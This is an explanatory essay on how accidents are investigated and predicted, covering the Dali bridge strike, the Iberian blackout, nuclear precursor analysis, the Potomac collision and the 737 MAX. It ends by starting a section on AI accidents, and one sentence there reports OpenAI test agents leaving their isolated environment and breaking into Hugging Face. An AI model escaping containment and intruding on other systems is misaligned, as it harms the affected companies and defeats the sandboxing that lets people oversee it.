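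The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every backup and that all other failures are independent. It also needs a value for beta, which is the hardest part because shared failures are rare, so engineers often have to borrow a figure from similar equipment. For a loss of fuel on the Dali, beta was 1. The model leaves out the possibility of one backup overloading another, just as the branching process leaves out shared causes such as a flood.

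### The Dali and the Baltimore bridge

Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali, nearly 1,000 feet long, was leaving Baltimore for Sri Lanka. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) reconstructs what followed almost second by second. The ship's generators fed a high-voltage network, and a transformer reduced the voltage for the lights, the steering pumps and the pumps that cooled the main engine.

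At 1:25:00, when the ship was 3,200 feet from the Francis Scott Key Bridge and moving at 8.9 knots, a signal wire lost contact inside a switchboard. The transformer's circuit breaker needed a signal through that wire to stay closed, so it opened, and the low-voltage network lost power. Without power the pumps stopped, the engine's cooling-water pressure fell, and the engine shut down automatically eight seconds after the blackout.

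The electrician restored the power by hand after 58 seconds. The steering pumps came back, but the engine stayed off, and a rudder is much less effective without a propeller pushing water over it. The generators' fuel pump did not restart by itself. At 1:27:04 the control system disconnected both generators because they were slowing down, and the low-voltage network failed again. Another generator took over within three seconds, and the electrician restored the low-voltage supply half a minute later. At 1:29:09 the bow hit one of the two piers beside the shipping channel at 6.4 knots. Six highway workers who had been repairing potholes died when the bridge fell.

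The cascade also left gaps in the evidence. The ship's voyage data recorder, the marine counterpart of a flight recorder, stopped storing speed, rudder and engine data three seconds into the first blackout because the part that handled this data had no backup power. Investigators filled the gap with the position and heading that the ship kept broadcasting by radio. They also had sound from the bridge, but the recorder had mixed the sound from several microphones and had not captured what the engine room crew said on the telephone.

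The alarm records did not explain the first blackout, so investigators set up the switchboard as it had been that night and left it running. After two days the power failed in the same way, again without warning. The shipbuilder's representatives attached measuring instruments, and when the power failed again a few days later, the data showed that a breaker had opened unexpectedly. The engineers could not close it, and while looking for the reason they found a loose wire. The breaker closed when they pushed the wire in. When they pulled it out, the ship blacked out as it had on the night of the accident, again with no alarm beforehand. The loose wire had the same effect as an operator's command to open the breaker, so the monitoring system detected nothing abnormal.

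Investigators can rarely reproduce a failure on the original equipment, as they did here, and doing so gives much better evidence than arguing a counterfactual on paper. The reproduction showed that the wire could cause such a blackout. In laboratory work, the NTSB found electrical burns on the wire's tip and on the terminal block, which made it likely that the wire had caused this one. A label sleeve covering the collar near the tip had kept the wire from going all the way in, probably since the ship was built in 2015. The investigators could not tell exactly when the wire slipped.

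The investigators also tested other explanations, including bad fuel, but an independent laboratory found nothing wrong with the fuel samples. The weather was calm, the crew was qualified, and tests for alcohol and drugs were negative. The Dali had lost power twice in port the day before, first because a crew member closed an exhaust damper by mistake and then because the same fuel pump failed to restart. The NTSB concluded that these blackouts had not affected the ship's fitness to sail.

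That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the blackouts in port were connected to the accident in two ways. The pump's failure was a precursor, an event that contains some of the steps of a possible accident, since it also caused the second blackout at sea. In recovering from that failure in port, the crew also exposed the ship to another one, because they began using the other transformer, which had been idle for at least seven months and whose breaker had the loose wire.

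The NTSB then worked out what each possible improvement would have achieved.

| Point in the sequence | Possible improvement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wire | Inspection with a heat-sensing camera | Might have revealed the bad connection |
| Transformer breakers | Automatic instead of manual control | Power back after 10 seconds instead of 58 |
| Main engine | No shutdown for low water pressure | Propulsion at least until the second blackout |
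| Fuel supply | The proper pumps, which restart by themselves | Probably no second blackout |
| Emergency generator | A start within the required 45 seconds instead of 70 | Steering 13 seconds sooner, probably too little |
| Anchor | Release as soon as the pilot ordered it | Probably too little time and distance left |
| Road crew | A direct warning | Perhaps enough time to drive to a part that stayed up |

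The improvements depend on one another. Automatic breakers would have restored power about two seconds too late to prevent the engine from shutting down. The crew could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds, but the NTSB considered that unrealistic in the dark with alarms sounding. The engine's designer had never asked for the shutdown, which was there because an earlier owner had wanted the engine to meet a particular set of rules. Without the shutdown, and with the proper fuel pumps, the pilots would probably have had both propulsion and steering for the last three minutes.

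A concrete and timber fender protected the pier, and four concrete-filled steel cylinders stood in the water near the bridge. In 1980 the fender stopped a ship about a tenth of the Dali's weight. Ships then grew larger, but the protection stayed the same. The Dali missed the cylinders and hit the pier with more than four times the force it could withstand.

Since 1991, the American association of state highway officials had recommended that owners of older bridges calculate the yearly risk that a ship collision would make the bridge collapse. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, was not required to do this and had not done it. After the accident, the NTSB did the calculation and found that the risk was almost 30 times the accepted limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for such an important bridge, or roughly 1 in 350 a year.

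The authority maintained that the Dali was solely at fault for the collapse, according to CBS News' *Loose wire on ship may have led to Baltimore Key Bridge collision*. Under the counterfactual test, both the wire and the weak pier can be causes, though the authority's position may be reasonable in a lawsuit. The pier may even be the better thing to fix. Coast Guard records show that large ships struck American bridges 328 times between 2002 and 2023, and only 15 reports cited a loss of power or propulsion. Better wiring would have prevented few of the other strikes, and stronger piers would have helped in more of them, though not when a ship was too tall and scraped the deck.

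### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The cascade on the Dali lasted about four minutes. On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, cutting power to more than 50 million people.

European rules require an expert panel to investigate a blackout of this size. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a panel of 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. Its leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies that the blackout had not affected, though the Spanish and Portuguese operators also had experts on it. The panel published the facts in October 2025 and the causes the following March. Companies that own power stations were not members, and the panel later asked for permanent rules on sharing data so that legal negotiations would not delay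 the next investigation.

The panel found that the problem was voltage, which has to stay within limits because excess voltage damages equipment. Operators control it with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines raise it. The sequence here comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's press slides, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the report.

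| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators calm it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage starts to climb. Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts. |
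| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses. |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants reached the level at which their protective devices cut them off. The first large loss came 57 seconds after the voltage began to climb, the next 19 seconds later, and the one after that within about a second. A branching process with a fixed λ cannot represent this acceleration.

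The blackout was also, in part, a common-cause failure. Spanish rules let wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When the plants produced less, they also absorbed less, just when more absorption was needed. Because so many plants followed the same rule, they all pushed the voltage up together.

These events were difficult to put in order because some were only fractions of a second apart. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes the losses near Badajoz, where a line disconnected at 12:33:16.460 and a second substation lost its plants 0.36 seconds later. The voltage recorded at the moment of the first loss was 435.4 kilovolts, but that reading may already have included the effect of the loss because of how the instruments calculate and time-stamp their readings. Plants had to stay connected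 up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The same reading could therefore come from a plant that obeyed the rules or from one that disconnected too early and raised the voltage itself.

The panel could not fully reconstruct the earlier swings because the grid had too few of these instruments, according to Digital Substation, a trade website. Grid operators could not monitor small rooftop solar systems at all, so the panel used data from two manufacturers of the systems' electronics. The data showed the systems switching off as the voltage rose.

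Under the official severity scale, the overvoltage that set off the cascade in Spain was not a violation. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its nominal level for only 16 seconds, according to the chapter of the panel's report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

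*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that the key problem was ineffective voltage control. Simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel also tested a popular rival explanation, that the grid had too little inertia, the resistance to sudden changes that heavy spinning generators provide and solar panels do not. When it simulated the same events with much more inertia, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with Europe.

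A document from EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, emphasizes instead that the number of large conventional generators able to control voltage was the lowest in recent years. This is compatible with the panel's finding, because these machines provide both inertia and voltage control, and on that day the grid needed them for voltage control.

The panel found several places where the spread could have stopped. Spain had reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some a few minutes earlier because the swings had lowered the voltage, and someone had to decide to reconnect them and then do it manually. Several conventional power stations that were required to control voltage met their target less than 75 percent of the time and faced no financial penalty for missing it.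 Wind and solar plants could have controlled voltage if the rules had required it. According to UKERC, the Spanish grid operator had already asked for that rule change and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

There was also hardly any safety margin, because Spain allowed voltages up to 435 kilovolts, about the level at which plants began to disconnect. Most of Europe stops at 420. Protective devices at some plants were set to disconnect even earlier than the rules allowed, or to do so without waiting for a brief spike to pass.

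The last line of defence worked as designed but did not help. Its designers assumed the danger would be too little power, so it disconnects customers when generation falls short. According to Enlit, the Spanish government's investigation found that disconnecting customers may have raised the voltage further by leaving the lines even more lightly loaded.

The panel mainly concluded that many factors interacted and none was the single cause. That is true of almost every large accident, and anyone who wants to avoid responsibility can quote it. The simulations are more useful because they show that one remedy would probably have worked and that a popular one would not have. The panel left liability to national authorities, whereas the government's report placed much of the responsibility on Redeia, the grid operator.

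### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents like these could not be eliminated. He developed the argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

1. In a system with thousands of parts and people, something is always failing, however careful everyone is.
2. Some systems are "interactively complex", so small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for. One part may serve several purposes, and operators see instrument readings rather than the process itself.
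3. Operators can't understand an unfamiliar combination quickly, and may make it worse by doing what they were trained to do.
4. Some systems are also "tightly coupled". Each step follows quickly from the one before, with no slack and no way to pause, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.
5. No organisation can manage both properties well. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling calls for strict central control, because there is no time for discussion.
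6. Extra safety devices don't solve the problem, since they add parts and connections of their own.

Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and restrict some other technologies, including shipping.

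The two cascades support some of these premises better than others. Both clearly show tight coupling and the trouble with safety devices, one of which stopped the Dali's engine while others disconnected the Spanish power plants. The cascades give less support to the premise about unforeseeable combinations. Nobody had predicted either full sequence, but people knew about many of the weak points. The society that certified the Dali said it would not have accepted the fuel pump in that role, and port officials in Baltimore had been discussing the growing size of ships since 2006. The Spanish operator had asked for better voltage control. People could have removed these weaknesses without understanding how they would combine.

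The best-known reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley. From the mid-1980s, they and their colleagues studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including American aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. They called these "high-reliability organisations".

Their strongest evidence concerns the fifth premise. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but the researchers found that when aircraft were landing every minute or so, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop a landing. Several people watched the same operation and listened to the same radio traffic, so when one person made a mistake, another was likely to notice and correct it. The crews also trained constantly, partly because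 so many of their members were new. An organisation can therefore switch between centralised and decentralised control, which Perrow had thought impossible.

The evidence is limited because disasters are rare, so a few years without one prove little, and because the researchers had chosen organisations with good records. A carrier can also wave off an aircraft and let it try again, which gives it slack that a tightly coupled system lacks. Leveson and her colleagues made a similar point about air traffic control, where controllers keep aircraft far apart so that one problem doesn't immediately cause another.

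Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the military's record to favour the high-reliability researchers, but found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. In 1968, for example, a bomber crashed near the Thule radar base in Greenland. If communications failed, its crew was to check that the base was still standing, so that nobody would mistake a broken cable for a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the base, the safeguard could have caused the false alarm it was meant to prevent. Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame kept people from learning from such events.

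La Porte and Rochlin answered that they had never claimed organisations could avoid accidents for ever. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because "sooner or later" sets no deadline and there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. The practical disagreement is about how much skilled people can reduce the risk, which depends a great deal on how long they have to act. On the Dali, the senior pilot had someone call his dispatcher within a minute of the blackout, and police cleared the bridge of traffic 48 seconds before the ship hit it. The NTSB credited them with preventing more deaths. The Spanish operators had less than a minute and a half between the first rise in voltage and the collapse, too little time to decide which reactors to reconnect.

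## How well past accidents and near misses predict future ones

People knew about many of the weak points in Baltimore and Spain before the accidents there. But a large organisation knows about thousands of weaknesses, and it needs a way to tell which could lead to disaster. Counting past disasters rarely helps, because there are too few. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead estimates how close each lesser event came to disaster.

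### Precursors, near misses and defects

A precursor contains some of the steps of a possible accident. It can be an event or an unnoticed condition, whereas a near miss is always an event. For example, a standby generator that has been broken for three months is a precursor, even if nobody has needed it and there has been no near miss.

A defect is a precursor only if it weakens some protection. In November 2023, staff at the Dresden 2 reactor in Illinois found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. A contractor concluded that the system would still have worked, so the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not count the air as a precursor, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

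A precursor can closely resemble the later accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor wanted the company to warn other plants, but it sent no warning. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

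### The nuclear precursor programme

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works. Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns, and a national laboratory screens out about 85 percent of the reports. For each remaining report, an analyst uses that plant's risk model, which covers the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor's core. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real event as failed, leaves everything else at its usual chance of failing, and calculates the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too. The analyst then considers what the crew could have repaired or worked around.

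Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid. Three barriers protect the core, and any one of them is enough: two diesel generators, which each fail 2 times in 100, and a steam-driven pump, which fails 5 times in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 50,000.

| Event | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, all barriers available | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 |
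| Grid lost, one generator under repair | 1 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Grid lost, one generator under repair, the other won't start | 1 × 1 × 0.05 | 1 in 20 |
| One generator broken for 73 days, grid never lost | 0.01 × (0.001 − 0.00002) | About 1 in 100,000 |

The last row needs a different calculation because nothing happened to test the barriers. If the plant loses grid power once every 20 years, the chance of a loss during those 73 days, a fifth of a year, is about 0.01. The analyst multiplies that chance by the extra danger from the broken generator.

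NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines a precursor as an event for which the result is at least 1 in a million. A precursor is "important" if the result is at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The events in the second and third rows of the table would therefore be significant precursors.

The example leaves out common causes. If a badly made part in both generators raised the second one's chance of failure from 0.02 to 0.2, the result in the second row would be 1 in 100.

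Real events vary in risk as widely as the invented ones. When the South Texas 1 reactor lost grid power in July 2024, its generators and pumps started, and the analysts put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million. Catawba 2, in South Carolina, lost grid power in February 1996 while a generator was out for maintenance, and the operators needed almost two and a half hours to close a breaker that should have connected emergency power. The analysts put the chance of core damage in that event at 2 in 1,000, which is 500 times as high.

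From 2015 to 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. A regulator that counted only the number of precursors would learn little about how much danger there had been. The threshold for classing an event as a precursor can also mislead, because it can vary by plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in 2024 scored 6 in a million, more than the South Texas event, but the NRC did not class it as a precursor. For events that shut a reactor down, the threshold rises with the plant's own risk from a standard kind of shutdown, and Waterford's was 18 in a million.

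The number of precursors showed no rising trend over the decade, which the NRC takes as a sign that its oversight works. But with about seven precursors a year, a moderate rise would be hard to tell from chance. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the record set in 1990 to 1992.

The method's main weakness is that it gives a probability of zero to any route to core damage missing from the model. Most of the plant models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts estimate those risks separately and more roughly.

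### The collision over the Potomac

Aviation has far more data on close calls than the nuclear industry does, but nobody made a calculation like this for Washington. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

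The helicopter, a Black Hawk, was flying along Route 4, which followed the river's east bank and passed under the approach to runway 33. The route's ceiling was 200 feet. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at that height over the bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal descent. The Black Hawk was about 100 feet higher than its altimeter probably showed, so its crew thought they were under the ceiling. They had told the controller they could see the jet, but were probably looking at another aircraft.

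Investigators found records of earlier close encounters in at least half a dozen separate systems.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, all airline flights at the airport | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | Helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Same radar data | Same | Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
| Radar, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | Within 500 feet | 348 |
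| Pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | Close calls with helicopters | 85 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | Close calls with helicopters | 90 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | Near misses at this airport | 0 |

Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* quotes the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying of the FAA, the aviation regulator, "The data was in their own systems." It was, but mostly as raw radar tracks that nobody had searched for this purpose before the accident. The total of 15,214 also looks worse in hindsight than it would have at the time. It comes from 944,179 flights and includes encounters in which a pilot could see the other aircraft and was legally responsible for avoiding it. There was no standard definition of "too close", so nobody could compare Washington with other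 airports.

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. It gives no such commands to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because it would raise too many false alarms there, and the crossing with Route 4 was well below that height. The lower rate of commands around Washington, 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7 across the country, was therefore a misleading indicator of the risk at the crossing.

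An automated FAA program also flagged 874 risky encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them one at a time, mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none as a near collision.

The tower's controllers did see the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, in the same place as the later collision, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or "continuity of government operations". The board found no written record of the request or an answer. In 2022 the group proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them where the aircraft later collided. The charting office refused because hotspots were for traffic on the ground. It did accept the group's changes to the boundaries of helicopter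 zones, made in response to noise complaints.

The FAA's rules required a yearly review of the chart, but the agency could not produce a record of one. The organisations outside the FAA each had only part of the information. The airline could not see the radar data, the Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, and most helicopter operators did not know they were setting off warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

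Over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopters on the stretch of Route 4 by the runway flew above the altitude ceiling at least once. This was probably the strongest evidence of danger, stronger than the figure of 15,214. An analyst using the nuclear method would have treated the ceiling as a failed barrier and asked what protections remained. For a helicopter beneath a landing airliner at night, those were a pilot's eyesight, a controller's attention and a warning system that could announce "Traffic" but not how to avoid it.

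### How the FAA answered the recommendations

The route chart came from an earlier near miss. In the mid-1980s controllers cleared an airliner and a helicopter to take off from the airport at about the same time, and the board recommended publishing a map of helicopter routes. The FAA published one in 1986 and never changed the routes much. A sensible remedy for one hazard can therefore contribute to another if nobody checks it again.

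After the 2025 collision, the FAA quickly addressed the most obvious problem. In March 2025 the board issued an urgent recommendation to close the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport whenever runway 33 was in use. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from the charts altogether, which the board rated as exceeding its recommendation.

The final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In September the board judged the FAA's responses to 11 of those 33 "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The main dispute is about ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and displays them in the cockpit. In the board's simulations, it would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The warning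 the jet's crew actually received came about 20 seconds before the collision and did not give the helicopter's position.

The board had asked for wider use of this equipment after earlier collisions. In November 2024, two months before the accident, the FAA replied that the existing requirements were adequate. A senior FAA official told the board's hearing in 2025 that the agency now supported a broader requirement, but by September 2026 it had not committed to a rule. Ryan reported in *NTSB* (2026) that the agency had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was working on six more.

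The board cannot compel action, so it has turned to Congress. In July it urged the House and Senate to reconcile their competing safety bills, as Ryan reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026). In November the National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned that safety risks remained at the airport and called for an assessment of its capacity, according to Ryan's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (2026).

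### The Boeing 737 MAX

In Washington, nobody had done the analysis. Boeing did do a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the design could cause harm, for the 737 MAX, but missed the failure that killed 346 people.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

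Boeing's analysts assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, pull back on the control column, correct the tail with a switch and, if necessary, turn off the motor that moved it. They therefore rated the failure "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and they forbid reliance on a single part only where its failure could be catastrophic. The assumption about pilots therefore also justified letting MCAS rely on a single sensor.

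The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by simulating only an unwanted movement of the tail. It had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also shake the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing had meanwhile raised the maximum distance that MCAS, its flight control software, could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

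The Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018 also had a precursor. The day before, the same MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the crew, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, turned off the motor. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's notes for the mechanics mentioned some of the warnings but not the shaking column or the switched-off motor. The next morning, another crew countered MCAS more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

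The FAA then reminded pilots how to turn off the motor. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a change to the design, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew turned off the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

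Three crews faced the failure in service, and one of them recovered. Three cases are far too few to give a precise recovery rate, but they are enough to reject an analysis that treated pilots as almost certain to recover. The FAA's forecast was much better because it came after a crash had shown how crews behaved, but the agency was wrong to tolerate the risk while waiting for a repair. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each event.

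### Heinrich's ratio

Many companies predict serious accidents more simply, by counting minor ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw these ratios as a pyramid and conclude that preventing accidents at the bottom will prevent a proportionate number at the top.

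Nobody can check Heinrich's original figures. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, looked for the records decades later and could not find them. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by almost 300 companies and got a different pyramid, with 10 minor injuries and 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. The ratio depends on the hazard and on what people count. Around Washington, it was 15,214 to 85 to 1 with one pair of distance-based definitions, and other distances would have given other numbers.

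The second claim, that fewer minor accidents mean fewer serious ones, matters more but has less support. In 2000, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. Saloniemi and Oksanen reported in 1998 that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be higher when the overall accident rate was lower. Part of the reason may be that careful companies report more incidents. Another is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, managers were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Rules about ladders and gloves can prevent such injuries without making a blowout less likely.

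Minor events are still useful for predicting a serious accident if they share its mechanism. The Lion Air flight from Bali, on which the aircraft had the same malfunction as on the flight that crashed the next day, was a better warning than many minor injuries among baggage handlers would have been.

### What a clean record proves

An absence of accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 333.

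The same rule works for time. The first Washington helicopter chart came out almost 39 years before the collision, and no helicopter had collided with an airliner there in between. Someone reviewing the route the day before could have concluded only that such collisions happened less than once in 13 years, which would not have shown that the route was safe.

The rule shows that testing can't practically confirm very low failure rates. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that from experience alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate. Engineers therefore have to rely on analysis, which depends on assumptions like Boeing's.

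The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and the rate stays the same. A thousand flights on clear afternoons provide little evidence about the risk of a flight at night, and a thousand runs of the same simulation may amount to a single trial. Old data lose their value when the system changes, as happened in Baltimore when ships became too large for the bridge's fender. In Washington, the helicopter routes stayed much the same while airline traffic increased. Experience with earlier 737s did not include software that kept moving the tail after the pilot had corrected it.

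Change can also make old data too pessimistic. Since the FAA closed Route 4 beside the airport, the encounters recorded there no longer predict much about the risk in Washington, though they may be informative about a similar crossing elsewhere. Fixing the hazards that precursor analysis finds makes the analysis hard to validate, because if the predicted accident never happens, either the fix worked or the prediction was wrong.

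### Nuclear risk estimates and the accident record

Nuclear power is the best-known test of such predictions, because engineers published their estimates before most of the accidents. In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study estimated that an American reactor would suffer a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later, when American plants had operated for a total of only a few hundred reactor-years. In 1982 the first precursor study, covering 1969 to 1979, estimated the rate of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, more than thirty times the earlier estimate. The industry disputed the new estimate, and much of the total came from a few events, including Three Mile Island.

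By the end of 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had three accidents with severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If we assume that accidents are independent and their average rate is constant, we can calculate how surprising this record would be under different estimates of that rate.

| Estimated rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more |
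|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.45 | 18% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The record therefore fits a rate of 1 in 10,000, makes 1 in 20,000 doubtful, and practically rules out 1 in 100,000 as a worldwide average. In 2016 the physicist Suvrat Raju reached a similar conclusion with a more careful statistical method. He argued that the accidents were enough to reject the industry's much lower estimates, even allowing for differences between countries and improvements over time.

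Defenders of the estimates reply that each one applies to a particular plant. Chernobyl's design was unlike any American reactor's, and the 1975 study examined only two American plants. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent accidents would also exaggerate the evidence, because one tsunami disabled all three reactors. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette analysed 216 nuclear accidents and incidents and found that events became less frequent after Chernobyl, though a few enormous ones still accounted for most of the damage.

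The objection about plant design is fair, but Fukushima is still evidence that the estimates were too low. The plant's designers had prepared for a much smaller tsunami, and a risk model built on their assumption would have given almost no weight to the one that struck. Such errors nearly always make the estimate too low, because an overlooked way for an accident to happen can only add to the risk.

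The 1975 study was more successful at identifying the kind of accident to expect. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. The later accident at Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and operators' mistakes.

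## How accidents involving AI have been investigated

In March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent twenty months finding out why, and could legally demand whatever it needed. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three people carried out the outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI by invitation.

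### The Uber test car in Tempe

A Volvo hit and killed a 49-year-old woman at 39 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with experimental self-driving software, and a paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The NTSB organised the inquiry much as it does for an air crash. Its specialists covered the road, the vehicle, the company's operations, human performance and the recorders. A separate group dealt only with the automation, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists one of the board's investigators as the group's chairman. The parties to the inquiry were Uber's self-driving group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation.

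Uber gave the investigators the car's data for the whole trip. They used it to work out, to a tenth of a second, how the software had classified the woman and predicted her path. The times here come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
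| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
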